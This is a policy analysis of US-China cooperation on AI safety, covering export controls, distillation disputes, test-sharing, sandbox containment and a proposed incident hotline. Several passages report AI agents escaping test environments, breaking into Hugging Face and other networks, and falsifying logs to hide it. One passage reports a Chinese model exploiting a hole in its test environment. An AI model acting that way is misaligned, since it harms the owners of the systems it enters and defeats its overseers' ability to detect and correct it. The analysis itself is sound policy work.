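US and Chinese AI companies do not appear to have opened a channel with each other on AI safety since the May 2026 summit, and neither do the two countries' technical institutes. The closest equivalent came in October, when a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays Politico's account of the visit. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Google DeepMind has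 taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

Concordia AI studies Chinese companies' safety work but does not build frontier models, so it can't report from inside DeepSeek or Alibaba. It can still correct mistaken beliefs about how those companies treat safety. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. An American engineer who believes they don't take the risks seriously may see little point in being cautious. The visit came within weeks of the Washington summit, but neither Ng nor her colleagues are reported to have said the summit led to it.

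Others have proposed more direct channels. As Trump arrived in Beijing in May, Chris Lehane of OpenAI suggested linking CAISI with other countries' safety institutes in a framework that could include China. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* called it unclear whether the administration would want China to take part. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) cites an anonymous source who told Reuters in September that Washington had floated a plan to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither government listed such a plan among the results of that month's summit. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* gives the lack of private-sector involvement as one reason to doubt that the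 incident channel will work.

In July, two months after the presidents agreed to resume talks, Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that some Chinese companies had refused to meet advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip to China. The refusal is weak evidence about safety work, because an engineer might be willing to discuss tests with another engineer but still think it dangerous to meet people who report to Congress.

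Commercial contact also continues. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its customers, and in November it exhibited alongside Chinese companies at a conference in Wuzhen, as did Intel and Qualcomm. There, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a United Nations telecommunications initiative on trust between people and AI agents, suggested that American, Chinese and European companies could work together on protocols for agents. In Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), she argues that such protocols would let agents from different makers interact securely. The need for secure interaction might give engineers a commercial reason to discuss safeguards, since a company loses customers if its agent accepts instructions from an impostor.

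American politics could discourage these contacts. Maxwell reports that two Republican lawmakers have begun investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, and that the administration has discussed making companies disclose it.

### What stands in the way

Export controls cover some technical conversations, so an American company that wants to tell a Chinese engineer more than it has published must first establish that the controls don't apply or get a licence from the Commerce Department. The department can grant a licence or rewrite its own rule without a new law. A statement by the two presidents does neither, although it might make officials more willing to approve an application. Shared safety commitments don't remove the licence requirement either. The department put Zhipu AI on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies, including any that signed the same commitments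 as Zhipu in Seoul, need a licence to send it any technology that the export rules cover.

Competition law is less of a problem for companies that compare safety tests than for companies that agree to slow down. Rivals can usually discuss safety methods lawfully if they don't discuss prices or product plans. But if they agreed to delay their next models, they could be accused of running a cartel. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and both the government and private parties can sue under it. China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically bans agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology, with some exemptions. The Justice Department could state in writing that it didn't intend to challenge a joint delay, but this would not stop private lawsuits. A summit statement would not protect the companies in court either, so they would probably want Congress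 to pass an exemption.

If export rules allow it, a company can share its own trade secrets without a summit, a licence or a new law, but it usually has good reasons to refuse. A detailed account of how a model failed a test may reveal how the company trained the model, and a confidentiality agreement gives little reassurance if the company doubts that a foreign court would enforce it.

Accusations of copying make companies even more cautious. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI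 companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

The dispute affects safety work because a joint test can produce the same material that a company would want for copying a model. If an American company gave a Chinese laboratory 50,000 of its model's answers to check for signs of deception, the laboratory could also train a model on them. A summit could make the public accusations less frequent, because the agencies that make them answer to the president. It would not settle which forms of distillation are lawful, which would require new laws, court rulings or a trade agreement. China already treats distillation as a trade matter. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, discussed Beijing's newer argument that a ban on distillation would itself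 be an unfair trading practice.

The most direct restriction came in June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit, when the US government used its export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Asia Society's analysts. It feared that foreign adversaries or criminals would "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Such an order rules out one of the simplest kinds of cooperation, in which a Chinese researcher runs a published test on an American model and compares the results with its developers. It could also stop Chinese citizens at American universities from doing such research. Because the order rests on existing rules, the government could withdraw it or license particular researchers without a new law. Trump could promise Xi either step, but the Commerce Department would still have to issue the withdrawal or the licenses.

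### What companies could safely tell each other

Singer and Sheehan both start with test design and would keep the discussion fairly general. Singer suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise the red teams that try to make a model fail. He would not let them explain the prompts they use to get sensitive data out of a model, because anyone could use those prompts against a model already on sale. He would also withhold the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where the same facts can help to cure or spread disease.

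Some of the most useful advice about testing is statistical and would help nobody build a weapon. Suppose a model tries to escape from its test environment once in every 1,000 runs of a task. A laboratory that runs the task 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no escape attempt, and may conclude that the model is safe. It would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. An American company could explain this to a Chinese one without describing any model. If the test concerned biological weapons, however, the questions and marking scheme should stay private, because a list of correct answers might serve as instructions.

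Sheehan argues for sharing general testing methods, despite the risk that they help someone build a dangerous ability. He told ChinaTalk that this case holds even if the United States stays ahead, because Chinese models' abilities would still matter. Under his proposal, each country would run tests for its own national-security reasons, rather than jointly. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them, and a developer can't take them back after finding a fault. About 70 per cent of the modified models on the AI platform Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

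Sheehan has also suggested containment of agents as a subject, which is promising for similar reasons. A better sandbox, or closed test environment, makes a model safer to test without making it more capable. A company could describe the kinds of escape it has seen and how it detected them. It should not describe an unfixed hole in its sandbox, since an outsider could use it to steal the model or let it out.

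Lessons from incidents are more sensitive because they involve a company's failures and often someone else's computers. At the Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", China Daily reported, beginning with limited information about incidents, including some that were already public. This approach would suit the attacks by OpenAI's agents, because the company has published an account of one of them. Engineers from both countries could discuss which alarms should have sounded earlier without seeing OpenAI's private logs. Deciding what to report during an incident is harder and would involve governments.

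Existing work on nuclear risks shows that companies can share a safeguard without revealing the dangerous knowledge behind it. Since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with the company on a filter that detects dangerous questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Asia Society's analysts think that preventing the spread of such weapons may be the easiest subject for technical exchange with China, since neither government wants others to acquire them. They consider cyberattacks much more sensitive, because the United States accuses China of hacking its critical infrastructure. However, Washington's plan for companies would have started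 with cyberattacks.

### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

A joint slowdown would require much more of the companies than exchanging test methods. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

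The essay gave Beijing reasons to take it that way. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argued that democracies can slow down to be careful only by as much as they lead, since otherwise China would overtake them, so they should make their lead as large as possible. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, they could delay by up to six months.

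In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Qian reports that several people in Washington said stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none could clearly say how large a lead it would need. Without a figure, Chinese companies can't know what lead would be enough. In the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

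Beijing had made its own demand two weeks before Amodei's essay. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks could begin, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). American federal law still doesn't require AI companies to report safety incidents, Delo notes, but the two governments held their first exchange three weeks later. The condition was probably a bargaining position, or applied to talks more ambitious than a first meeting.

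Trump did not want a slowdown either, and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials were therefore answering a company executive who also wanted to limit their country's access to chips, not a proposal from the American government. Ng told Politico that American researchers had asked her whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. Neither government is known to have made the other that offer.

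On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would wait at least six more weeks before starting to train a new model, and called for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Amodei also used his essay to back three bills that would tighten export restrictions on chips and other advanced technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. His support for the bills gives anyone in Beijing who read his September essay as an attempt to contain China another reason to think so.

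China may still restrain its own companies. Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is the problem. Official guidance already calls for developers to check a model's safety during training. But the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it gives independent evaluators no legal right to continuing access inside a company. Amodei has proposed such access for American laboratories. Delo reports that Beijing has sent officials from its internet regulator and main planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could also make Beijing less willing to let companies publish open-weight models. Judging by its response to COVID-19, she expects Beijing would shut other countries out rather than tell them what had happened.

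## Whether governments act on what unofficial talks produce

Two official agreements on AI, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the 2026 plan for an incident channel, resemble earlier work by unofficial experts. Nobody who negotiated either one has said publicly that the idea came from the experts. The evidence that the experts influenced these agreements therefore comes mostly from comparing texts and dates.

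### Geneva and Lima

The best-known claim of success concerns the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in May 2026 that it "helped lay the groundwork" for the official talks in Geneva in 2024. They did not name an official who had used the experts' work, or an agenda item that had moved from the dialogue to the official talks. Brookings published their next article on the subject, so they are not entirely independent of it.

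According to one account, the Geneva meeting focused on military uses of AI, which would fit an unofficial dialogue that began with that subject. But people who attended remember arguments about runaway AI and chips. If they remember correctly, the experts in the dialogue had spent much of their time preparing for a subject that was not the meeting's focus.

The evidence is better for the Lima statement, which closely matches what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, credits the statement to years of track two work. However, experts who know their own governments well tend to agree on wording those governments could accept, so the texts might match even if no official had read what the experts wrote.

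In a second article, MacCarthy and Schonander give an account of the Lima statement that implies a smaller role for the experts. They say each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Kimmel adds that the governments had themselves chosen nuclear command as a subject to work on in 2024, so officials could have reached the statement without the experts.

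The experts could still have helped by showing each government what the other would accept. An American official deciding whether to propose the sentence would have wanted to know if Beijing would see it as a trap, and Chinese experts who had already agreed to it were a fairly good guide. Sarah Beran's account of military talks describes US officials using track two in much the same way. A historian would need a negotiator's notes or a dated memo from the dialogue to the White House to establish this for Lima.

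Ideas probably reach the Chinese government more easily, because officials can ask people who attended an unofficial meeting what happened there. According to Asia Society's analysts, China's Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts for AI advice, particularly a Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two other Tsinghua professors with influence inside the system, have signed the red-line statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

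The analysts say that American officials, including those who test models for the Commerce Department, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety experts, even at international meetings that both attended. Kimmel also wants governments to get closer to "the margins" of the unofficial dialogues. If useful ideas from experts are failing to reach officials, American officials are probably missing more of them than Chinese officials are.

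The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen could have drawn on existing expert work. Bessent left open what human involvement requires, and the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary, which covers autonomous weapons and human-machine interaction, was an obvious place to start defining it. Neither government has said that it consulted either institution. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said.

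### Expertise and authority

Asia Society's analysts blame slow progress partly on what they call the "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the people who can decide what happens to it. A group of experts might therefore design an excellent test that no office in either government could both judge and make a company use.

The analysts divide governing frontier AI into five tasks: testing models, assessing threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, negotiating with other countries, and making the political decision. No agency in either country does all five. The table summarises how the analysts describe the main bodies.

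| Body | What it can contribute | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models | Companies cooperate voluntarily, and it can't block a release |
| National Security Agency | AI and hacking expertise, and great influence in Washington | As an intelligence agency, it is an awkward choice for early talks with China |
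| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy and helped to draft the June 2026 executive order on AI | Its remit is network defence, not model testing |
| Energy Department | Runs classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks | These are only part of the problem |
| State Department's arms control bureau | Experience of arms control and escalation | Arms control may not suit products sold by private companies |
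| Treasury | Leads the AI dialogue and has access to the president | A small staff and little history in AI |
| **China** | | |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Requires security assessments and registers AI services | Its authority centres on online content, algorithms and data |
| Foreign Ministry | Speaks for China in international AI talks | Lacks the technical staff and rank to direct other agencies |
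| National Development and Reform Commission | Growing influence over AI policy | Concentrates on industry and data centres |
| Commerce Ministry | Controls exports and handles trade disputes | Higher-ranking bodies can step in on sensitive cases |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | Some can test models for extreme risks | No authority to set national policy |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng | Runs trade talks with the United States | Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology policy |

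CAISI is a US government office with its own testers, while its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself. If CAISI wanted to compare results with China, the Chinese government would first have to decide which institute should respond.

The United States began to fill its own gap in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable models. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can measure a model's hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order is mostly about cyberattacks. The benchmark used to decide which models it covers is secret, because publishing it could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. The order may therefore give American officials more expertise that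 they can't discuss with China.

Discussing access to models also causes trouble, because Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly judge a system's safety without using it, and people in Washington can easily read that as a request for sensitive technology. Close cooperation between US companies and security agencies strengthens Beijing's belief that the companies work for the American state.

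The analysts conclude that leaders who endorse talks without giving agencies the means to carry them out get "a channel, not a process". A channel exists once each side knows whom to call, but a process also needs staff who work together regularly and successors who continue that work. Their main example is the Geneva dialogue, which lapsed when Biden's officials left.

But the Geneva talks don't prove that weak agencies were to blame, because the next administration was openly contemptuous of AI safety and might have dropped a well-staffed dialogue too. The Lima statement better shows where the argument applies. The two governments made a promise about who controls nuclear weapons without any shared ability to test a model, but they would need that ability for a promise about which models are safe to release. The analysts also limit their own claim, saying that mistrust and rivalry remain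 fundamental.

### Do the two governments want the talks to succeed?

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also describes a gap between expertise and authority, but considers the main obstacles "less technical than political". Some critics in Washington doubt that Beijing wants the talks to achieve much. Domino Theory reported that Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He would combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls, so that Washington could write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to consider looser controls in return for a safety pact, since the controls haven't stopped China from building powerful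 AI.

Kimmel also describes critics' argument that a government content with the present situation can gain by prolonging a negotiation, because it gets something to list among the summit's results and looks responsible while nobody writes a binding rule. The two sides can also agree to the same words and mean different things by them, as with Xi's "secure and controllable" AI. Critics add that Beijing was slow to keep earlier promises on trade and cyber theft, including one from 2015. Kimmel notes that the American side may also have reasons to talk and do nothing.

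The record since May 2026 only partly supports the critics. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the discussion left out chip controls. Within a week, Beijing had agreed in writing to set up a channel, so if it had been holding out for chips, it gave way quickly.

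Beijing may have wanted a less direct benefit, though. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that stopping the "spiral" of new export controls is very important for China. A friendly agreement on AI could help with that even if nobody mentioned chips.

The dialogue's slow start is just as hard to interpret. Bessent gave a timeline of four to eight weeks, but the dialogue took about eighteen to start. Critics would expect such a delay if a government were stalling, and Asia Society's analysts would also expect it if the two governments lacked the right agencies. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which fits either explanation.

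Chinese critics suspect Washington of using safety to contain their country. Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, published an essay in September accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten "ideological security", which American negotiators would not list as an AI risk. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* recounts that China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal for a slowdown a "self-serving bid for profit".

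American officials have given these critics some reason for suspicion. After Shenzhen, Bessent said keeping a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. McGuire's plan to stay ahead and then push China to adopt American rules is close to what Beijing says it fears.

The two countries may also see the danger differently because their models are not equally advanced. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies, and said developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, argues that speeding up is the wrong answer. It notes that a Chinese model has already exploited a hole in its test environment, and that official Chinese guidance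 issued in September warns of AI accelerating its own progress beyond human control.

Kimmel accepts many of the American critics' points but does not think they make cooperation hopeless. He would leave export controls to the economic talks and accept that the two sides will never agree on censorship. They could still discuss risks that threaten both countries. Singer also wants narrow talks, and thinks they have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese laboratories have begun their own research on extreme risks.

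MacCarthy and Schonander answer the worry about concessions by saying the dialogue should not be a negotiation. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces particular risks, and neither would make its safety measures depend on what the other did. Beijing would then gain nothing by holding out, but Washington would also give up any means of getting China to do something it didn't already want to do. That may be acceptable for advice on testing, but it would not be enough for a joint limit on dangerous models, because each side would keep to the limit only if it believed the other was doing so too.

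Some former officials defend the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" because it shows Washington where Chinese AI is going. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument is a good answer to anyone in Congress who sees talking as a favour to China, but it also gives a Chinese security official who reads it a reason to stop engineers from attending. Chinese delegates can also learn where American AI is going.

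### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel polled seven former officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from track two or AI safety work. The poll gives a rough idea of how each group judges the prospects.

Both groups scored the twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for value and for feasibility. Feasibility meant the chance of meaningful progress "given the numerous failure modes of U.S.-China dialogue". Kimmel took some subjects from the Oxford team's paper on promising topics for US-China dialogues and others from news coverage of the planned talks.

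The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software a feasibility rating above 50 per cent. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help with the software, but says the repairs would need close cooperation. The track two group was more optimistic than the former officials about nearly every subject, and thought the subjects more urgent.

Four subjects ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, nuclear risk, and the risk that current or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on one or two subjects, particularly weapons risks, because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments want much the same thing.

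The numbers can't support much more than that. Kimmel relied on contacts and referrals, so people who share his outlook may be over-represented. Even a random sample of seven would be unreliable. If all former negotiators were evenly split on whether a subject was feasible, at least five of the seven would still take the same side about 45 per cent of the time. Kimmel's phrase about failure modes may also have encouraged low scores, if the respondents saw it.

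It is also hard to say which group is the better judge. The former officials have seen promising talks collapse, but most of their experience comes from before both countries took AI risk seriously. The track two participants know the subject but probably hope to see their own work used. Kimmel published the results before the September summit, where the governments agreed to set up an incident channel.

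### The incident channel as a test

A channel for warning of AI accidents should be one of the easiest things for the two governments to build, because neither gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. If they still fail to build one, the reason is more likely to be a lack of capacity than a conflict of interests.

The channel is also the best recent candidate for an idea that governments took from experts. Lawfare had published an argument for an AI hotline that cited the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement, and Xiao had asked for a way to communicate about incidents before the May summit. Soon after the summit, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out a provisional design. Bessent made his proposal that September. By then, however, OpenAI's agents had broken into other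 organisations' computers, and officials who knew about nuclear hotlines could have got the idea from those break-ins rather than from the experts.

The design needs several parts that don't yet exist. Suppose an American company is testing an agent late on a Friday. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital group in Wuhan, where patients' records disappear from doctors' screens.

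The hospital may notice the attack before the company does. VOA reports that OpenAI's agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity when they attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. If the Wuhan case followed the same timeline, Washington would have nothing to tell Beijing for a week.

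A Chinese company might also be slow or reluctant to disclose a problem. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October, outside investigators were again the first to report a problem publicly, when they described a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

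Once the American company knows, it needs to tell someone in government. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. American federal law still doesn't require this, so on Friday night the company's lawyers could advise it to wait until it knew more. China has listed AI security incidents in its national emergency plan since 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They would start building the channel anyway, because AI may advance faster than governments can write reporting rules.

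The official who receives the report must decide whether it describes an incident that Beijing should hear about. Karson and Koh would count a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, in a way that endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A hospital being unable to read its patients' records might meet this test, but the break-in at an Australian government health data portal probably would not.

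Triolo suggests a much lower threshold: any autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. That would cover the Australian case and many smaller ones. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give staff regular practice, but it would also force companies to reveal more of their failures to a foreign government. With a high threshold, staff from the two countries might speak for the first time during a crisis.

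Before the governments' first exchange in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. Trump and Xi did not agree on a definition in Shenzhen. Asked what the "minimal" safeguards they had discussed would involve, Trump said they had not gone into definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

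Each government would need someone who can make calls and understand the ones it receives. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear warnings, run the American end with CAISI's help, and that China's Foreign Ministry and the CAC run the Chinese end. They have more confidence in the CAC's technical ability than Asia Society's analysts do. They also want civilian hosts, because militaries are quicker to cut contact in a political dispute, and China has left military hotlines unanswered before.

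The governments have so far given the job to Bessent and He Lifeng. Both are civilians, but neither runs an agency that could explain how an AI agent got into a hospital's network or how to remove it. Xiao suggests starting modestly, by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

Karson and Koh would limit the call to technical facts and leave out intelligence and arguments over who was responsible. An American official could tell Beijing which addresses the agent was using and how to block it. But Beijing would first want to know whether someone had sent the agent on purpose, so the call would have to deal with responsibility to some extent. The exchange might also help the caller. Xiao notes that an open-source Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face.

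A working channel would also make silence more suspicious. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an American AI system found in its hospitals was sent deliberately, and that Washington would promptly report 80 per cent of real accidents and falsely report an accident in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. A prompt call would lower Beijing's estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 per cent. No call would raise it to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent. A company that took a week to discover its own accident could therefore make its government look guilty. To interpret the silence correctly, Beijing would need to know how often companies miss such accidents, which is a reason for the two sides to discuss detection before anything goes wrong.

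The person who answered in Beijing would have to reach the hospital, the police and perhaps Xi's office. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Once the hospital was working again, the two sides would need to compare what each had known and when. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body that would conduct such reviews, agree on definitions, exchange routine information and write the notification procedures. The body would follow the model of the regular meetings where the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea, but would also include technical officials and people from industry.

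Regular contact of this kind would also give the staff some practice before an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, states in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Karson and Koh propose that the staff make routine calls when nothing is wrong. Unofficial experts could help by running the Wuhan case as an exercise, with serving officials from both countries attending to see where it breaks down.

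## What earlier US-China summits achieved on technology

American and Chinese leaders made promises to each other about technology long before they discussed AI, and several of those promises are old enough to judge by their results. A 1979 agreement encouraged scientists from the two countries to work together, and a narrower version is still in force. In 2015 the two presidents promised not to steal companies' secrets by hacking, during a large but temporary drop in such hacking. Crisis hotlines have the worst record, because Beijing has sometimes refused to answer.

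### The 1979 science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology in Washington on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Unlike the presidents' statements on AI, it mentions people outside government. Article 4, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), commits both governments to "encourage and facilitate" contacts between universities and other institutions as well as between government agencies. Other articles allow joint research, conferences and exchanges of scholars. They also promise "best efforts" to get visiting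 researchers in and out of each country promptly, so a Chinese professor who wanted approval for a visit could cite an agreement that Deng had signed.

The agreement also created a Joint Commission, with a chair from each country, that would normally meet once a year. The White House science office and its Chinese counterpart would run the programme between meetings. Individual agencies then wrote their own accords on subjects such as health, energy and farming. By 2024 there were about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements. Under Article 11, those accords would remain valid even if the main agreement ended.

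Unofficial scientific contact began before the agreement. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024), a history of the agreement, describes small scholarly exchanges that grew after Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, when scientists could meet more easily than officials. In July 1978 Carter sent his science adviser, Frank Press, to Beijing with the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation. The Americans were ready to expand cooperation immediately, but the Chinese leaders wanted diplomatic relations first, which DeMarco attributes to their hope of winning concessions on Taiwan. This is good support for the view that large-scale scientific contact with China needs a political decision by top leaders, although the 1979 decision was to establish diplomatic relations, a far bigger step than mentioning AI in a summit readout.

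The Chinese also did much of the drafting. On 1 January 1979 they sent Washington a text that closely followed their agreements with France and West Germany, and the Americans returned an expanded version two days later. DeMarco thinks the Chinese draft may be why the agreement covers more than government programmes, unlike most American science agreements. The two governments read it differently for decades. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, Washington thought it governed only the US government's work, while Beijing saw it as support for scientific cooperation in general. The Chinese reading probably mattered more, since American professors didn't need the agreement to work with Chinese scientists.

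After the agreement, American officials still decided case by case whether to license exports of sensitive technology. The first general easing of these controls for China came in 1981, through a separate decision by the Reagan administration. The agreement also gave American researchers little protection from their own government. The two sides amended and renewed it in 2018, the year the Justice Department began the China Initiative. CSIS reports that joint US-Chinese publications have declined since then, although China's collaboration with the European Union kept growing.

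For most of its history, the two governments renewed the agreement every five years without much debate. They added an annex on intellectual property in 1991 and revised it in 2018. By 2023, critics in Washington were arguing that China had gained far more from the agreement than the United States had. Among other examples, they cited a 2017 finding by American patent officials that China had commercialised more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement, with no commercial benefit to the United States. After two six-month extensions, the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December, in Biden's last weeks in office, the governments signed a five-year extension. Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024) dates the extension from the day of the lapse, so it will expire in August 2029.

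The revised agreement applies only to work between the two governments. It covers basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies, according to McKenzie's *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats* includes AI among those technologies. *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), on the Chinese intellectual property law blog China IPR, objects to leaving out the private sector, arguing that private participants are often more exposed than officials when relations are bad.

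The extension also says that neither government should arbitrarily detain visiting researchers or stop them from leaving the country. This new protection applies only to activities under the agreement, so an American professor who goes to Shanghai for an unofficial workshop on AI safety isn't covered. Four weeks after the Lima summit, the two governments had removed the agreement's encouragement of unofficial scientific contact. CSIS says it is unclear whether the change will affect work with Chinese scientists, and suggests that universities publicly adopt the agreement's principles.

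### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

The presidents' 2015 promise about hacking followed more than two years of growing American pressure. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers, the first time it had charged another government's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people responsible for serious hacking.

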